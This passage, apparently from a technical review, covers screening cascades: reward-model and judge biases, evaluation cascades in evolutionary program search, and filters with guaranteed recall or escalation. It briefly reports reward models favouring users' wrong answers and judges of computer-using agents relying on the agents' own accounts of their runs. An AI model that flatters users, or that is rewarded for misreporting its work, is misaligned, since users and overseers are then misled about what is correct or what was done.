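The preference for answers that agree with the user was harder to remove. When Fein and colleagues deleted the corresponding direction, the reward models also became less likely to favour the user's answer when it was right, or got worse in other ways. The best of the five still favoured the user's wrong suggestion almost a quarter of the time, so a correct answer that contradicts the user is at risk of a low score even with a good reward model.

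Rewards also correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. The average strength was about 0.1, though some individual correlations were 0.2 to 0.4. This is less convincing evidence that good answers are lost, because the test did not hold quality fixed. Answers in the style of a better model might be better.

### African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared how 17 reward models scored the same text in White Mainstream English and African American Language (also called African American English). They took 1,843 prompts from a benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated the prompts and answers into African American Language using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked.

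When text was translated into African American Language, the reward models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", the better answer was a refusal. One reward model scored the refusal higher in the original dialect, but after translation it gave a higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

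All 17 reward models also scored the translated answers lower than the originals, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations (median 0.65). Even when the user's prompt was in African American Language, every model scored an answer in White Mainstream English higher.

The results for text written by people are much less clear. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs, most of them tweets in African American Language with human translations into mainstream English. Six reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American version higher, and two showed no significant difference. The tweets are a poor test of how reward models treat chatbot answers, because they had no prompts and did not resemble such answers. The machine translations are also flawed. Speakers of African American Language rated the rules for changing spelling only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness,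 so the reward models may partly have penalised odd spelling.

The practical loss also depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language had less trust in a chatbot that used the dialect than in one that used standard English. Discarding an answer translated into the dialect may do these users little harm if an equivalent one survives. The reward models' lower accuracy is a more serious problem because a worse answer may reach these users.

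### Original answers

Evidence that reward models score original answers too low is limited. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a metaphor or a slogan. They compared the average ratings with the scores of six reward models. The correlation was lower than in the full set both among answers that people rated about equally and among answers on which the annotators disagreed.

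Neither result shows that original answers get low scores. Any imperfect scorer correlates less with human ratings when the items are similar in quality, as happens when a proxy is tested only on the items it let through, and noise in the human ratings lowers the correlation further. The samples are also small, since the most disputed 2% to 16% of 750 answers is only 15 to 120 answers. But Jiang and colleagues do show that reward models give different scores to answers that people consider equally good, so a filter would choose between them for reasons most users don't share.

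Their better-known claim is that language models all produce similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute parts of it in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, but they don't dispute the results on reward models. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. About 80% of the 750 answers compared time to a river, but 45 contained a comparison that appeared in fewer than seven answers. So an ordinary pool contains unusual answers, and whether users see them depends partly on the filter.

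### What a score gap does at a cut

The median gap in Mire and colleagues' machine-translated test was 0.65 standard deviations. Suppose a pool contains two equally large groups of answers of equal quality, and one group scores lower by that amount. Suppose also that scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. The table shows how many answers survive when a filter keeps the top of the combined pool.

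| Share of pool kept | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 37% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 15.3% | 4.7% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.28% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 0.019% | 10 |

The disparity grows as the cut gets stricter because a bell curve thins out faster further from its centre. A strict cut is far from the centre of both groups, but it is 0.65 further out for the lower-scoring group, so almost none of that group passes. A team that tests its filter at a loose cut and then tightens it will underestimate the disparity.

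These percentages are only illustrative, because the reported gaps come from paired comparisons. If Mire and colleagues divided by the spread of the differences within pairs, the gap could be smaller when measured against the spread of the scores themselves. If the two versions' scores had a correlation of 0.8, for example, the gap would be about 0.41, and the ratio would be 2.1 at the 10% cut and 3.0 at the 1% cut.

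A constant penalty matters only when penalized answers compete with unpenalized ones or must reach a fixed pass mark. If every candidate for a prompt uses the same dialect, all their scores fall by the same amount and their order stays the same. Rare kinds of answers in a pool of common ones are most at risk. With the 45 unusual metaphors among 750, if all the answers were equally good and a judge read the top ten, fair scores would leave about a 55% chance that no unusual metaphor reached the judge. If the reward model marked the unusual metaphors down by 0.65 standard deviations, that chance would be about 90%.

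### Cheap and expensive judges on hard cases

Paying for a better scorer matters most on difficult cases. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-using agents, which carry out tasks in ordinary software by clicking and typing. A judge reads the record of a run, including the last few screenshots, and decides whether the agent completed the task. Three people labelled each of 1,019 runs, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. A hard subset of 284 runs, 86 of them successful, consists mostly of cases on which the three labellers had disagreed.

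Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge on the full set of 1,019 records and cost about $100 to run. Among existing judges that cost less than $3, Gemini 3 Flash had the best accuracy on the hard set. OS-Shepherd-9B, which the researchers trained from Qwen3.5-9B, cost $1.36 to run.

| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hard runs | Good hard runs accepted | Failed hard runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
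| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 57.0% | 86.0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 59.5% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.7% | 39.4% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 60.2% | 66.3% | 57.6% |

The gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Flash grows from 2.7 points on all runs to 12.7 on the hard ones. But a judge that marked every run as failed would score 69.7% on the hard set, because 69.7% of those runs failed. If successes and failures get equal total weight, the gap grows only from 1.8 points to 4.5.

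The cheap judge, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted failed runs more often than it rejected good ones. It accepted about 74 of the 86 good runs, compared with about 60 for Claude Opus 4.8, but it also accepted about 110 failed runs, compared with 60 for Opus. Sun and colleagues found this leniency in most judges and traced it to their reliance on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, far more than any change to the screenshots did.

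In a cascade, it is better for the first filter to be too lenient than too strict. If Gemini 3 Flash passed the 74 good runs it accepts to Claude Opus 4.8, Opus would reject at least 14 of them, so the second stage would lose more good runs than the first. Training a judge to be stricter can make it a worse first filter. OS-Shepherd-9B catches four times as many failed hard runs as the model it was trained from, but it accepts only 57 of the 86 good ones, while the original model accepts 84.

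Not every low-cost model is lenient. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than Gemini 3 Flash on the hard runs, yet it rejected more than half of the good ones. A team choosing between the two by accuracy would pick Haiku as its first filter and discard far more good runs.

### Combining weak scorers

A cheaper remedy is to combine several weak scorers in the hope that their errors cancel out. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Weaver that does this. In one experiment, 33 reward models and language-model judges, none larger than 72 billion parameters, scored answers from Llama 3.3 70B.

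A plain average gives a poor scorer as much influence as a good one. Weights learned from correct labels did better by up to 11.2 percentage points, but this required labels for the whole test. With labels for only 1% of it, the advantage disappeared. Weaver instead estimates each scorer's accuracy mainly from how often it agrees with the others:

1. It converts every score into a vote for or against the answer, and drops the least reliable scorers.
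2. It uses a few labelled examples to estimate what share of answers are correct.
3. It finds the accuracies that best explain how often each pair of scorers votes the same way.
4. It combines the votes, giving more weight to the more accurate scorers, and picks the answer most likely to be correct.

With this method, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7% on a set of reasoning and mathematics tests, about 14.5 points higher than with a single answer. The researchers also trained a small 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined score. It kept 98.7% of the accuracy and used up to 99.97% less computing, so a team could use it as a first filter.

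Step 3 assumes that the scorers' errors are independent among correct answers, and also among incorrect ones. A bias they all share breaks this assumption. Suppose each scorer's output is the answer's true quality, minus a penalty for hedging, plus random noise. Averaging the scores reduces the noise but not the penalty.

The consequences can be calculated for two groups of equal size, where the best tenth of answers count as good and a filter keeps the top-scoring tenth of the combined pool. The calculation assumes that each scorer's noise varies as much as quality does and that one group scores 0.65 standard deviations lower than the other.

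| Scorer | Good answers kept, higher-scoring group | Good answers kept, lower-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 61% | 28% |
| Average of 33 scorers | Over 99% | 31% |

Averaging recovers nearly every good answer in one group but hardly any in the other. Adding more scorers would not help the second group, where recall stays near 30% even with no noise. Overall recall still rises from 44% to 65%, so a team that looked only at the total would think averaging had worked very well.

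Weaver's weighting could even make a shared bias worse, because it treats agreement between scorers as a sign of accuracy. If most scorers give hedged answers low scores, a scorer without that bias would disagree with them and might be given less weight. Whether this happens depends on how many hedged answers the pool contains.

Sun and colleagues found that a majority vote of three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point. The best judges tended to fail on the same runs. In 99% of cases, at least one judge in the pool had the right verdict, but the votes did not show which judge to trust.

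Labels help only if they cover the kinds of errors the scorer will encounter. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) used false statements denying that an event had happened to select a model for checking statements about videos. On false statements that got a detail of the event wrong, this model was 8.9 points less accurate than one selected using that kind of error. It also produced only about half as much improvement when used to choose among another model's answers. Similarly, a calibration set without hedged or unusual answers can't show which scorer rates them fairly.

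### When the judge has the same bias

If a proxy is biased, loosening the cut lets more of the answers it underrates reach the judge. In the dialect example, keeping 20% of the pool instead of 10% raises the lower-scoring group's survival rate from 4.7% to 11.3%. This rescues good answers only if the judge is less biased against them than the proxy was.

Human reviewers may not correct the reward models' bias against hedged answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* also examined the human choices used to train reward models and found that annotators were biased against hedged text, although they did not favour emphatic text. The reward models probably learned their bias from these choices. Even if more hedged answers pass the filter, similar annotators reviewing them will reject many.

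Language-model judges have similar problems. In Jiang and colleagues' Infinity-Chat data, their scores, like those of reward models, tracked human ratings less closely on disputed answers. They also have trouble judging originality. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) tested four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, as judges of 60 pieces of creative writing. Their accuracy was between 52% and 57%, close to guessing. Those models are now old and the test was small, but a team should check that its judge can identify original answers before paying to score more answers with it.

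If the final stage compares answers with a key, runs a program or checks a proof, a hedge in front of a correct answer makes no difference, as long as the software can extract the answer. Passing more candidates to this kind of judge would recover correct answers that are hedged, wordy or contradictory. No such check exists for advice, essays and metaphors, so a team has to find people who value the kinds of answer that its reward model marks down.

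## Evolved programs: testing on a few tasks before testing on all

A reward model scores an answer from its text, so it can score a whole class of good answers too low. When the output is a program, a developer can run it and use a small part of the full test as the first filter. Systems that use a language model to improve a program over many rounds often filter this way. They build new programs from the ones they keep, so when the filter discards a good program, they also lose the programs they could have built from it.

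### Programs bred from programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that the user supplies a starting program and some code that scores any version of it. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It draws an earlier program, the parent, from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. A language model proposes changes to the parent.
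3. The scoring code runs the changed program, the child.
4. If the child is promising, it enters the database with its score.

The parents of later programs come from the programs with better scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares this process to natural selection.

Scoring one program can take around 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve lets users set up an evaluation cascade. A small trial run catches faulty programs. The rest face increasingly difficult tests, and a program reaches the next test only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. AlphaEvolve used a cascade when searching for faster ways to multiply matrices, and it found a method for 4 × 4 complex matrices that needs 48 multiplications instead of 49. Novikov and colleagues switched off several parts of the system to measure how much each contributed,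 but they did not test the cascade this way, so their results do not show what the search lost by using it.

One set of changes behind the matrix results took 15 mutations. If a search needs 15 improvements in a row and a cascade passes 90% of good children, the chance that all 15 pass at the first attempt is 21%. Random rejections do little harm, because the search then needs an average of 1.1 good proposals per step instead of one. But if the cascade rejects one of the 15 steps every time, that line of programs ends there.

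In practice, a cascade can reject most programs. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a run of 1,500 rounds with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. About 12% of the programs passed the cascade and entered the database. The paper estimates that the cascade reduced computing by a factor of about eight. That is roughly 1 divided by 0.12, so the estimate seems to leave out the computing used by the early tests.

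Partial credit can reduce these losses. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises AlphaEvolve users to give a score of 0.8 to a program that passes four of five correctness tests. AlphaEvolve ignores a program if the scoring code returns no score, even if the program needs only one small fix to work.

### Successive halving

Successive halving spreads the testing over several rounds. Every program gets a few tasks, the better half gets more, and so on until one program is left. In this invented example, there are eight programs and 40 tasks. Parentheses mark scores the procedure never collects.

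| Program | First 10 tasks | First 20 tasks | All 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 16 | 30 |
| B | 8 | 15 | 29 |
| C | 8 | 14 | (27) |
| D | 7 | 13 | (26) |
| E | 6 | | (32) |
| F | 6 | | (24) |
| G | 5 | | (21) |
| H | 3 | | (13) |

The procedure returns A, although E would have solved the most tasks. E was unlucky in the first ten tasks. If those ten are a random draw from the 40, a program that solves 32 of the 40 has a 9% chance of solving six or fewer of the ten. The procedure takes 160 runs (80, then 40, then 40) instead of 320, and A solves two fewer tasks than E.

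### A cascade on four benchmarks

In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured what a complete search loses by using a cascade. They evolved scaffolds, which are programs that control how a language model divides up a task, calls tools and tracks its work. They used two evolution frameworks, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, and four benchmarks: DROP (reading with arithmetic), HotpotQA (questions that need several facts), HoVer (fact-checking) and IFBench (following instructions). Each run made about 80 proposals, and they repeated every run with three random seeds.

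Full evaluation tested every program on all 300 search tasks. The cascade tested each program on 20% of them and promoted it to the full set if it met a top-25% threshold. The researchers then took the program that each search selected and scored it on about 300 fresh tasks. The table gives the mean score and the standard deviation across seeds.

| Benchmark | ShinkaEvolve, full | ShinkaEvolve, cascade | AdaEvolve, full | AdaEvolve, cascade |
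|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.883 ± 0.016 | 0.864 ± 0.014 | 0.884 ± 0.016 | 0.820 ± 0.040 |
| HotpotQA | 0.713 ± 0.007 | 0.718 ± 0.014 | 0.727 ± 0.030 | 0.738 ± 0.036 |
| HoVer | 0.727 ± 0.018 | 0.729 ± 0.038 | 0.773 ± 0.090 | 0.792 ± 0.109 |
| IFBench | 0.466 ± 0.029 | 0.468 ± 0.021 | 0.452 ± 0.012 | 0.452 ± 0.022 |
| Average | 0.697 | 0.695 | 0.709 | 0.701 |

The cascade ran 55% as many tests as full evaluation in ShinkaEvolve and 56% as many in AdaEvolve. Token use in ShinkaEvolve fell less, to 66% of full evaluation's, probably because better programs tend to use more tokens per task and the cascade tests those programs most.

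If the cascade had promoted exactly a quarter of the programs, it would have run 40% as many tests as fully testing every program (0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8). The actual figures imply that it promoted about 45% of them, probably because programs improve during a search, so more than a quarter of the new ones beat a threshold based on older ones. A program that stopped after 20% of the tests may also have been able to become a parent on its partial score, since the frameworks work with estimated scores.

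### What three seeds can show

Each seed starts a separate search that produces different programs, so the final scores vary even when nothing else changes. Three seeds are enough to detect a large effect. When Luo and colleagues ran AdaEvolve without any evaluation and took the last working program, the average score fell from 0.709 to 0.591, a drop of about four times the standard error of the difference.

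The cascade's measured effect is too small to distinguish from zero. The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the change in average score that runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 1.7 in ShinkaEvolve, and from a loss of 6.5 to a gain of 4.7 in AdaEvolve. A large average loss is therefore unlikely in ShinkaEvolve, but the experiment cannot show that the cascade is as good as full evaluation in either framework.

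In AdaEvolve, the score on DROP fell from 0.884 to 0.820. This could be chance, because it is the largest of eight differences and its interval runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2. It could equally be a real loss that doesn't show up in the averages. Running more seeds would settle the question.

A result from a few seeds may also not hold at another budget. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three search strategies on five tasks, using different numbers of seeds and rounds. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one seed was best with forty.

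### The same tasks for every program

A search mostly needs to know which of two programs is better, and it can learn this more reliably by giving both the same tasks. If programs *a* and *b* each run on *k* randomly drawn tasks, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

(σ²_a + σ²_b − 2σ_ab) / *k*,

where σ²_a and σ²_b are the variances of their scores from task to task and σ_ab is the covariance between them. When the programs run on separately drawn tasks, the covariance term disappears. Evolved programs are often near-copies that succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the covariance is large and sharing removes much of the noise.

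Suppose two programs each solve about 70% of tasks and disagree on 10% of them. If each is tested on 60 tasks, the standard deviation of the difference in their scores is 8.4 points when they get different tasks and 4.1 points when they get the same ones. If one program is truly three points better, the test ranks them correctly 64% of the time with different tasks and 77% of the time with the same tasks.

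Luo and colleagues checked this on 24 searches in which they knew every program's score on all 300 tasks. They replayed each search as if the first ten programs had run on every task and later ones on only 60. Then they counted how often the resulting estimates correctly ordered two programs whose full scores differed by at most three points.

| How they chose the 60 tasks | Close pairs in the right order |
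|---|---|
| Informative tasks, the same for every program | 73.2% |
| Informative tasks, different for each program | 67.4% |
| Random tasks, the same for every program | 64.9% |
| Random tasks, different for each program | 62.6% |

Guessing would get 50%. Sharing adds 2.3 points when the tasks are random, so it explains only part of the gap between 73% and 63%. The rest comes from choosing informative tasks, which some programs solve and others fail. A task that every program solves doesn't help tell them apart. If two programs disagree on 10% of all tasks but on 30% of the informative ones, 60 informative tasks will contain about 18 disagreements, compared with about six in 60 random tasks.

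Tasks chosen for being informative are not a representative sample, so a program's average on them is not comparable with another program's average on all 300. EvalAlloc, the method Luo and colleagues built from these findings, therefore uses a statistical model to estimate each program's score on the full set. It tests the first ten programs on the full set, tests each later program on 54 shared tasks and six of its own, and ends with successive halving over every program the search produced. It averaged 0.708 in ShinkaEvolve and 0.723 in AdaEvolve, with about half as many tests as full evaluation. Those scores are slightly higher than full evaluation's, but with only three seeds, the gains could be due to chance.

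Sharing tasks has a drawback in an evolving search. A program that happens to do badly on the shared tasks will do just as badly if the model writes it again, so the random error from the developer's draw of tasks becomes systematic for the rest of the run. EvalAlloc's choice of tasks may add to this problem because it treats tasks that none of the first ten programs solved as uninformative. A later program that is the first to solve them could get little credit until the final selection, which draws tasks from the whole set.

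### How many tasks are enough

Testing a parent and child on the same tasks does not make up for using too few tasks. GEPA, which evolves the prompts of language-model systems, runs both on the same small batch. According to *AdaGEPA* (2026), the child goes on to full testing only if its average on that batch is strictly higher. Suppose that on 7% of all tasks the child succeeds and the parent fails, and on 3% the parent succeeds and the child fails. With a batch of five tasks, this better child would pass only 27% of the time, mainly because the two usually get the same score. With 60 tasks, it would pass about 78% of the time.

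Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) evolved optimization algorithms in *AdaEva* and found that the right number of test tasks depends on the problem. They compared four fixed test sizes (one task, a quarter of the tasks, half and all) with two adaptive methods, successive halving and racing. In racing, programs run on further tasks, and a program drops out once a statistical test shows that it is behind. The researchers gave every method the same total number of test runs and used five seeds.

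The experiments covered 14 combinations of framework, problem and language model. In each, the methods were ranked by how well their algorithms did on new problems. Racing ranked first in eight combinations and in the top two in ten. Full evaluation was worst or second worst in 11 of the 12 combinations outside BBOB, a set of 24 varied mathematical functions. Full evaluation gave the most precise scores but used up the budget on few programs, while the adaptive methods examined 2.5 to 10 times as many.

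| Problem | Tasks in the full set | Agreement between tasks | Average tasks per program in racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | 25 | 1.00 | 7.0 |
| Travelling salesman | 64 | 0.03 | 12.5 |
| Flow-shop scheduling | 64 | 0.61 | 19.3 |
| BBOB | 72 | 0.66 | 22.8 |

Kendall's *W* measures how much the tasks agree on the ranking of the programs, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for the same order on every task. In bin packing, any one task gives the right order, so testing on one was enough. Testing on one task also worked fairly well for the travelling salesman problem, despite the low agreement, because the programs were so close in quality that picking the wrong one hardly mattered. On BBOB, searches that tested each program on one task scored only 0.20, while every other method scored above 0.33. A single BBOB task covers one of the 24 functions, and a program can do well on that function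 and badly on the rest.

A developer can also set an acceptable error rate and test until the evidence is strong enough to meet it. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) run a parent and a batch of children through the tasks in the same random order. They stop when the evidence shows either that a particular child is good enough to replace the parent or that none is. The method limits the chance of each kind of wrong verdict. In six recorded searches where a model rewrote its own instructions, it needed 19.4% of the scores on average and made no wrong verdicts. Because it does not rank the children, it may accept one and discard a better one.

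### Retesting the leaders

Small tests are noisy, so they also promote some programs that were merely lucky. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examines scaffolds for the AIME mathematics contest that earlier methods had selected using about 100 test runs each. The accuracy of these scaffolds fell by more than ten points on a new year's problems, while the accuracy of a simple majority vote among several answers fell by only about five. The new problems were probably harder, which would explain the part of the drop that both methods shared.

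They recommend a two-stage cascade in which every scaffold takes a small test and the top 20% take a larger one. They estimate that this needs half as much compute as giving every scaffold the larger test. This holds if, for example, every scaffold answers each question three times and the top 20% answer it ten more times, for an average of five runs instead of ten. With this cascade and a comparison that depends less on averages, they found a scaffold that beat all those chosen without it and did about as well as a majority vote among ten answers. The scaffolds in this experiment were independent samples from a language model, so rejecting one did not remove a parent of later scaffolds.

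### Why the losses are small

The first and last stages of these cascades use the same kind of task and the same scoring code. If the developer draws the tasks at random, a program's score on 60 of them is an unbiased estimate of its score on all 300, and the error shrinks as the sample grows. On average, no kind of good program scores lower on the sample than on the full set, whereas a reward model scores good hedged answers too low.

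The estimates are also fairly accurate. In the replays by Luo and colleagues, estimates based on 60 tasks had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 with scores on all 300. The correlation is this high partly because the 60 tasks are included in the 300. Under the normal model from the drug-pipeline section, a filter with a correlation of 0.75 keeps about 95% of the best tenth of programs if it promotes 45% of all programs, but only about half of the best tenth if it promotes 10%. The losses in the four-benchmark experiment were therefore mild as much because the filter promoted a large share of programs as because the estimates were accurate.

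When the filter rejects a program by chance, the database usually still contains close relatives of it. The tests saved can be used on more programs, as they were in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

These advantages weaken when the first stage uses a different kind of test from the last. AlphaEvolve's cascade allows easy tests before hard ones, and the easy tests are not a random sample of the hard ones. A sorting method that is slow on short lists but fastest on long ones would always fail a first test on short lists.

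Some systems replace the sample with a language model's judgment. In *EvoAlloc* (2026), Dai, Wang and colleagues have a model read each proposed program, along with its parent's score and the remaining budget, and decide whether to test it. Their searches matched the baseline's performance with 59% to 82% fewer full evaluations. But if rejected programs were never tested, systematic errors in the model's judgments would go unnoticed, and a program cannot become a parent without a full evaluation. Dai and colleagues therefore run the full test on a random 30% of the programs the model rejects. They use the results in later decisions about what to test, and return these programs to the search.

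## Filters with a recall target, escalation of doubtful cases, and audits of rejects

A developer can learn what a filter discards by testing a random share of the rejects, as EvoAlloc does. A developer can also set the filter's threshold to keep a chosen share of the good candidates, or use the filter only for clear cases and send doubtful ones to the judge. All three methods need extra judging, and with each, the filter may still discard some good candidates.

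### A cut with a stated recall

Biologists at Stanford University had about nine months of video of flowering bushes, or 1.4 billion frames, and wanted to find the frames with a hummingbird, which were fewer than 0.1% of the total. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a database search. The proxy is an image classifier that gives every frame a score from 0 to 1. The judge, which database researchers call the oracle, is a person or a much more expensive model. The biologists asked for at least 90% of the hummingbird frames, with at most a 5% chance of getting fewer.

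The obvious method is to draw a random sample of frames, have the judge label them, and choose the highest cutoff that passes 90% of the good frames in the sample. Kang and colleagues tried this method 100 times on each of several datasets. It missed the 90% target in up to half of the runs, and on one dataset recall fell as low as 20%.

These failures are due to chance. A sample overstates recall about as often as it understates it, so a cut that passes exactly 90% of the good frames in the sample has a roughly even chance of passing less than 90% of all good frames. The shortfall can be severe when good items are rare. The dataset with the worst result had 50 hummingbird pictures among 50,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain one on average. If the sample contains exactly one, the method puts the cut at that picture's score. The picture is equally likely to be any of the 50, so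 the cut has only a 12% chance of passing at least 45 of them.

Kang and colleagues allow for luck by requiring more than 90% recall in the sample. They estimate how high the sample's recall could plausibly be at a cut whose true recall is only 90%, and then choose a cut that does at least that well:

required recall in the sample = *U* / (*U* + *L*),

where *U* is an upper confidence limit for the number of good frames above the obvious cut, and *L* is a lower limit for the number below it. Suppose the sample contains 100 good frames, 90 above the obvious cut and 10 below. For a 5% risk of failure, *U* is about 116 and *L* about 1.4, so the final cut has to pass 98.8% of the good frames in the sample, or 99 of the 100. With 1,000 good frames in the sample, the requirement falls to 93.1%. A small sample therefore forces the cut down and lets more bad frames through.

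To find more good frames with the same number of labels, Kang and colleagues sample high-scoring frames more often, with weights based on the square root of the proxy score. A frame with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much in the recall estimate, which removes the bias from uneven sampling. They draw 10% of the sample evenly from the whole dataset in case the low proxy scores are wrong. For the hummingbird pictures, 1,000 labels at 8 cents each cost $80, compared with $4,000 for labelling everything.

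The guarantee holds even with a bad proxy, but the cutoff then falls until nearly everything passes and the filter saves almost no work. The guarantee also requires labels from the data that the filter will screen. In one test, Kang and colleagues set a cutoff for 95% recall using a full set of labelled pictures, then applied it to the same kind of picture in fog. It kept only 54% of the hummingbirds. A team that screens model outputs would need new labels after changing the generator or the type of prompt.

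A recall target does not limit the number of bad candidates that pass. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (Kang, 2025), a survey of this field, notes that a user who also wants high precision can have the judge check every candidate above the cut. The result is an ordinary screening cascade, except that the first stage has a known recall.

### Docking a tenth of a library

A similar guarantee is available for a fast filter placed in front of docking. Luttens, Cabeza de Vaca and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens*, used conformal prediction, a method that turns any classifier's scores into predictions with a chosen error rate. It works as follows:

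1. Dock one million random compounds from the library and label the best-scoring 1% "virtual actives".
2. Train a classifier on 80% of the million to recognise virtual actives from their chemical structure alone.
3. Set the other 200,000 aside for calibration. About 2,000 of them are virtual actives.
4. For each new compound, calculate the share of calibration actives that look no more active to the classifier than it does. If this share is at or below the chosen error rate, rule out the label "active".
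5. Rule out "inactive" in the same way, by comparing the compound with the calibration inactives.
6. Dock the compounds for which "active" is the only label left.

The calibration compounds and the new compounds are random samples from the same library, so a new virtual active has about a 12% chance of falling among the 12% of calibration actives that look least active. An error rate of 12% therefore wrongly rules out about 12% of the virtual actives. A poor classifier has the same error rate but labels more compounds as both active and inactive.

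Luttens and colleagues tested this on 234 million compounds with known docking scores, for two receptors that matter in Parkinson's disease.

| | A2A adenosine receptor | D2 dopamine receptor |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate chosen for the most single-label predictions | 12% | 8% |
| Compounds left to dock | 25 million | 19 million |
| Virtual actives among them (recall) | 87% | 88% |
| Compounds left at an error rate of 1% | 3.0 million | 2.6 million |
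| Recall of the 10,000 best scorers at 1% | 80% | 64% |

A lower error rate leaves fewer compounds to dock and loses more good ones because the method rules out labels less often. At 1%, many compounds keep both labels, and the team does not dock them. A good compound can therefore be lost without counting as an error. This may also explain why recall for the dopamine receptor was 88%, rather than 92%, at an error rate of 8%. The error rate limits the loss of good compounds only if the team also docks those that keep both labels.

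The researchers then searched 3.5 billion compounds and docked only the five million that the classifiers rated most confidently as active. They calculate that this cut computing by a factor of 568, although their abstract gives a factor of more than 1,000. For the dopamine receptor, 49% of the docked compounds were virtual actives, an enrichment factor of 49. Since recall is the enrichment factor times the fraction selected, the search kept about 7% of the library's virtual actives (49 × 5 million / 3.5 billion). That was plenty because the team tested only 31 compounds, two of which bound to the receptor.

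Like ChemSTEP's, these recall figures are measured against docking scores, not laboratory activity. Luttens and colleagues also ran their classifiers on compounds already known to bind the two receptors, and the classifiers labelled 92% and 86% of them virtual actives. This is only a partial check, because it covers only compounds that earlier searches had found.

### Deciding only the clear cases

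Kang also describes filters with two thresholds. The filter accepts candidates above the upper threshold without further checks, discards those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the judge. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) applies this idea to language models that choose the better of two answers. A cheap model's verdict stands only if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold calibrated on human judgements. Otherwise, a stronger model takes over. The calibration guarantees that the system agrees with people at a chosen rate on the cases it decides.

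*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses escalation to find documents that fit a description, such as film reviews that recommend the film. A small model first reads extracted passages. If its confidence is too low, it reads the whole document, and if its confidence is still too low, GPT-5.5 decides. *CascadeFilter* sets the two confidence thresholds together, because a looser first threshold leaves less room for error at the second. For each possible first threshold, it starts with the strictest second threshold and loosens it until a statistical test on a labelled sample fails. The test requires at least 90% agreement with GPT-5.5, with a 5% risk of being wrong. *CascadeFilter* then uses the cheapest pair that passed.

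On average over 13 tasks, 14.6% of documents reached GPT-5.5, and accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 71.6% for the small model alone. But when good candidates are rare, a filter can have high accuracy and low recall.

He and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover recall, and one of their tasks shows why this matters. The system had to find the rare flight-booking conversations that ended in a cancellation. Its accuracy was 90.7%, but its macro-F1 was only 0.594. F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1, and macro-F1 averages it over the two classes. These figures imply an F1 of about 0.24 for the cancellations, so the filter must have missed many of them, flagged many other conversations by mistake, or both.

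The guarantee may also have failed on this task. Agreement with GPT-5.5 fell below 90% in six of 20 repeated calibrations, which would happen only about once in 3,000 times if each calibration really had a 5% risk of falling below 90%. He et al. say they still have to reconcile these counts and their cost figures with the records of the runs.

### Confident mistakes

Escalation saves money only if the proxy tends to be less confident when it is wrong. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested this on 495 claims, each paired with a document. People had labelled 297 of the claims as supported by their documents. The cheap verifier, Jev, returns a verdict and a probability but no text. When Jev's confidence was too low, the claim went to GPT-6 Astra. The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights supported and unsupported claims equally, averaged over 11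 datasets.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims approved | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade, 29.9% escalated | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Escalating exactly Jev's mistakes | 82.9% | 12.1% | $1.60 |

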